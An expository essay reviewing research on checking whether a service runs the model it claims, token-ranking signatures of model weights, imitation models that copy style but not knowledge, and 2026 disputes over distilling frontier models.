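A user may want to check whether an online service really runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only a few outputs per prompt. The user collects several completions of each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, and counts the positions where two completions have the same token. If the sources differ, completions from the same source tend to match more often than completions from different sources. For each prompt, the expected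 score is proportional to

$$\sum_i\sum_t\big(p_i(t)-q_i(t)\big)^2,$$

where pᵢ(t) and qᵢ(t) are the probabilities that the trusted copy and the service put token t at position i. Like the one-bit distinguishers of Hu and colleagues, the score ignores relations between positions.

Despite this blind spot, the test detects small changes to a model. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, averaging ten completions each, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tried the test on models with weights rounded to save memory and on models with a hidden watermark in their text. The median detection rate was 77.4%, though rounding to 16 bits was much harder to detect. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

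In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. No provider saw the results before publication.)

A later method, the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, needs only one completion per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the user puts it in order with about 100 completions from a trusted copy, based on how highly the trusted copy ranks the tokens in each. If both sources run the same model, the service's completion is equally likely to have any position in that order.

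These tests set a very high bar for a distilled student, since even a lightly fine-tuned version of the original often fails them.

### A signature in the order of the tokens

An even stricter test uses the order in which a model ranks its possible next tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that each model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, and its final layer has a list of d weights for each token. To score a token, it multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Because d is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, most rankings can never occur.

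If d is 2, for example, each token is a point in the plane, and the text so far determines a direction. The ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, each pair of tokens swaps places twice. Ten tokens form 45 pairs, so the model can produce at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

Anyone who has a model's final layer can efficiently check whether the model could have produced a given ranking of tokens. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 complete rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model, and trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The new final layer could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. For larger models, part of a ranking can be enough. The top 2,481 of about 100,000 tokens in one ranking from Olmo 3 8B ruled out its instruction-tuned version.

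To forge this signature, a copier must construct a final layer that can produce the same rankings as the target. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for a copier who knows every ranking the target can produce. They also tried to forge the signature of a random layer with 128 tokens and d = 64. They generally could not fit more than 50 rankings, and the layers that fit 48 could produce none of 2,000 other rankings from the same target.

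The theorem covers the worst case, so forging the signature of a typical model might be easier. It also covers only forged weights. Whether someone can invent convincing rankings without forging weights is an open question, and a ranking replayed from the target always passes the check. The check also requires the service to reveal long enough rankings, but complete rankings would leak an approximation of the final layer, so Finlayson and colleagues suggest revealing only the top d tokens.

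The signature identifies a model's weights, not its abilities. A student model trained on the target's text has a different final layer, so it fails this test no matter how good its answers are.

### Matching the style without the knowledge

People can overestimate an imitation's abilities when it copies the original's style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers then compared the imitations' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. The workers were asked only to judge quality, so their ratings don't show whether they could have told the two apart. The researchers also left programming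 out of the prompts because crowd workers can't judge it reliably.

The imitation matched ChatGPT's style almost as closely as a second ChatGPT response did. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation also gave a list 81% of the time, and a second ChatGPT response did so 83% of the time.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia content, ChatGPT scored 31%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before broad imitation training and 15% afterwards. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions, it scored 27%. A distinguisher that grades the answers therefore has an advantage of 0.16 against the broad imitation and 0.04 against the specialised one.

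Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a little fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Starting from a better model improved the imitations far more than training on more ChatGPT conversations did.

### What later students learned

Copiers can now start from much stronger models. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B to 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems and 91.5% of 164 programming tasks. It also scored 8.20 out of 10 for open-ended conversation, though the judge was the model it had started from. These scores don't show how much the student learned from its teacher, because it was already capable before this training and Jiang tested only students trained on the teacher's responses.

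For mathematics, the student needed the teacher's reasoning steps but not its exact wording. A student trained on the teacher's final answers without the working solved only 31.4% of the mathematics problems, while one trained on heavily paraphrased responses solved 69.4%, which is within the margin of error of the original 67.8%. Removing the working didn't lower the programming score, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning.

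AI companies also describe distillation mainly as copying capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude to copy its reasoning, coding and tool use. Some requests had Claude grade responses for use in reinforcement learning. A student model trained on such grades need not imitate Claude's responses, so its text may not resemble Claude's. Anthropic identified the campaigns mainly from account and network data and published no test scores for the resulting models.

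Anthropic also expects these student models to lose Claude's safeguards, but Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations became less toxic and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. The prompts may explain the difference. Gudibande and colleagues used general conversations, while the campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on work such as coding, where the training data would contain few refusals from Claude.

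In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called the model "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled it from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET at Georgetown University).

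How much distillation contributes to such models is unclear. The law and policy site Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how they get so close with far less computing power. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the US government's disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

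### Distinguishable but not inferior

A grader can distinguish a copy that is worse at a task, but may also easily distinguish one that is no worse. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are similar in size, yet a single response is almost always enough to tell them apart. An extra training step completely changed Pythia's ranking signature, but such tiny changes to the weights are unlikely to affect its abilities noticeably.

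Two models can also be hard to tell apart by their text even when one is much more capable. In one comparison, Gao and colleagues detected every swap between models from different families, but only 75% of swaps between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Sun and colleagues likewise found different sizes of Qwen much harder to separate than models from different developers. Both methods are more sensitive to how a developer trained a model than to how capable it is.

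Gao and colleagues also compared statistical distance with accuracy on programming problems. The distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart even though both sources solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one source wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

Someone deciding whether a student can replace its teacher should therefore grade both on the intended tasks. A style classifier could reject a student that is better than its teacher and accept one that is worse. Tracing a model's origin instead requires a feature that survives further training, whether or not it relates to ability. The ranking signature doesn't survive a single training step. Stylistic habits can pass from teacher to student, but a model might also learn them from ChatGPT conversations posted online.
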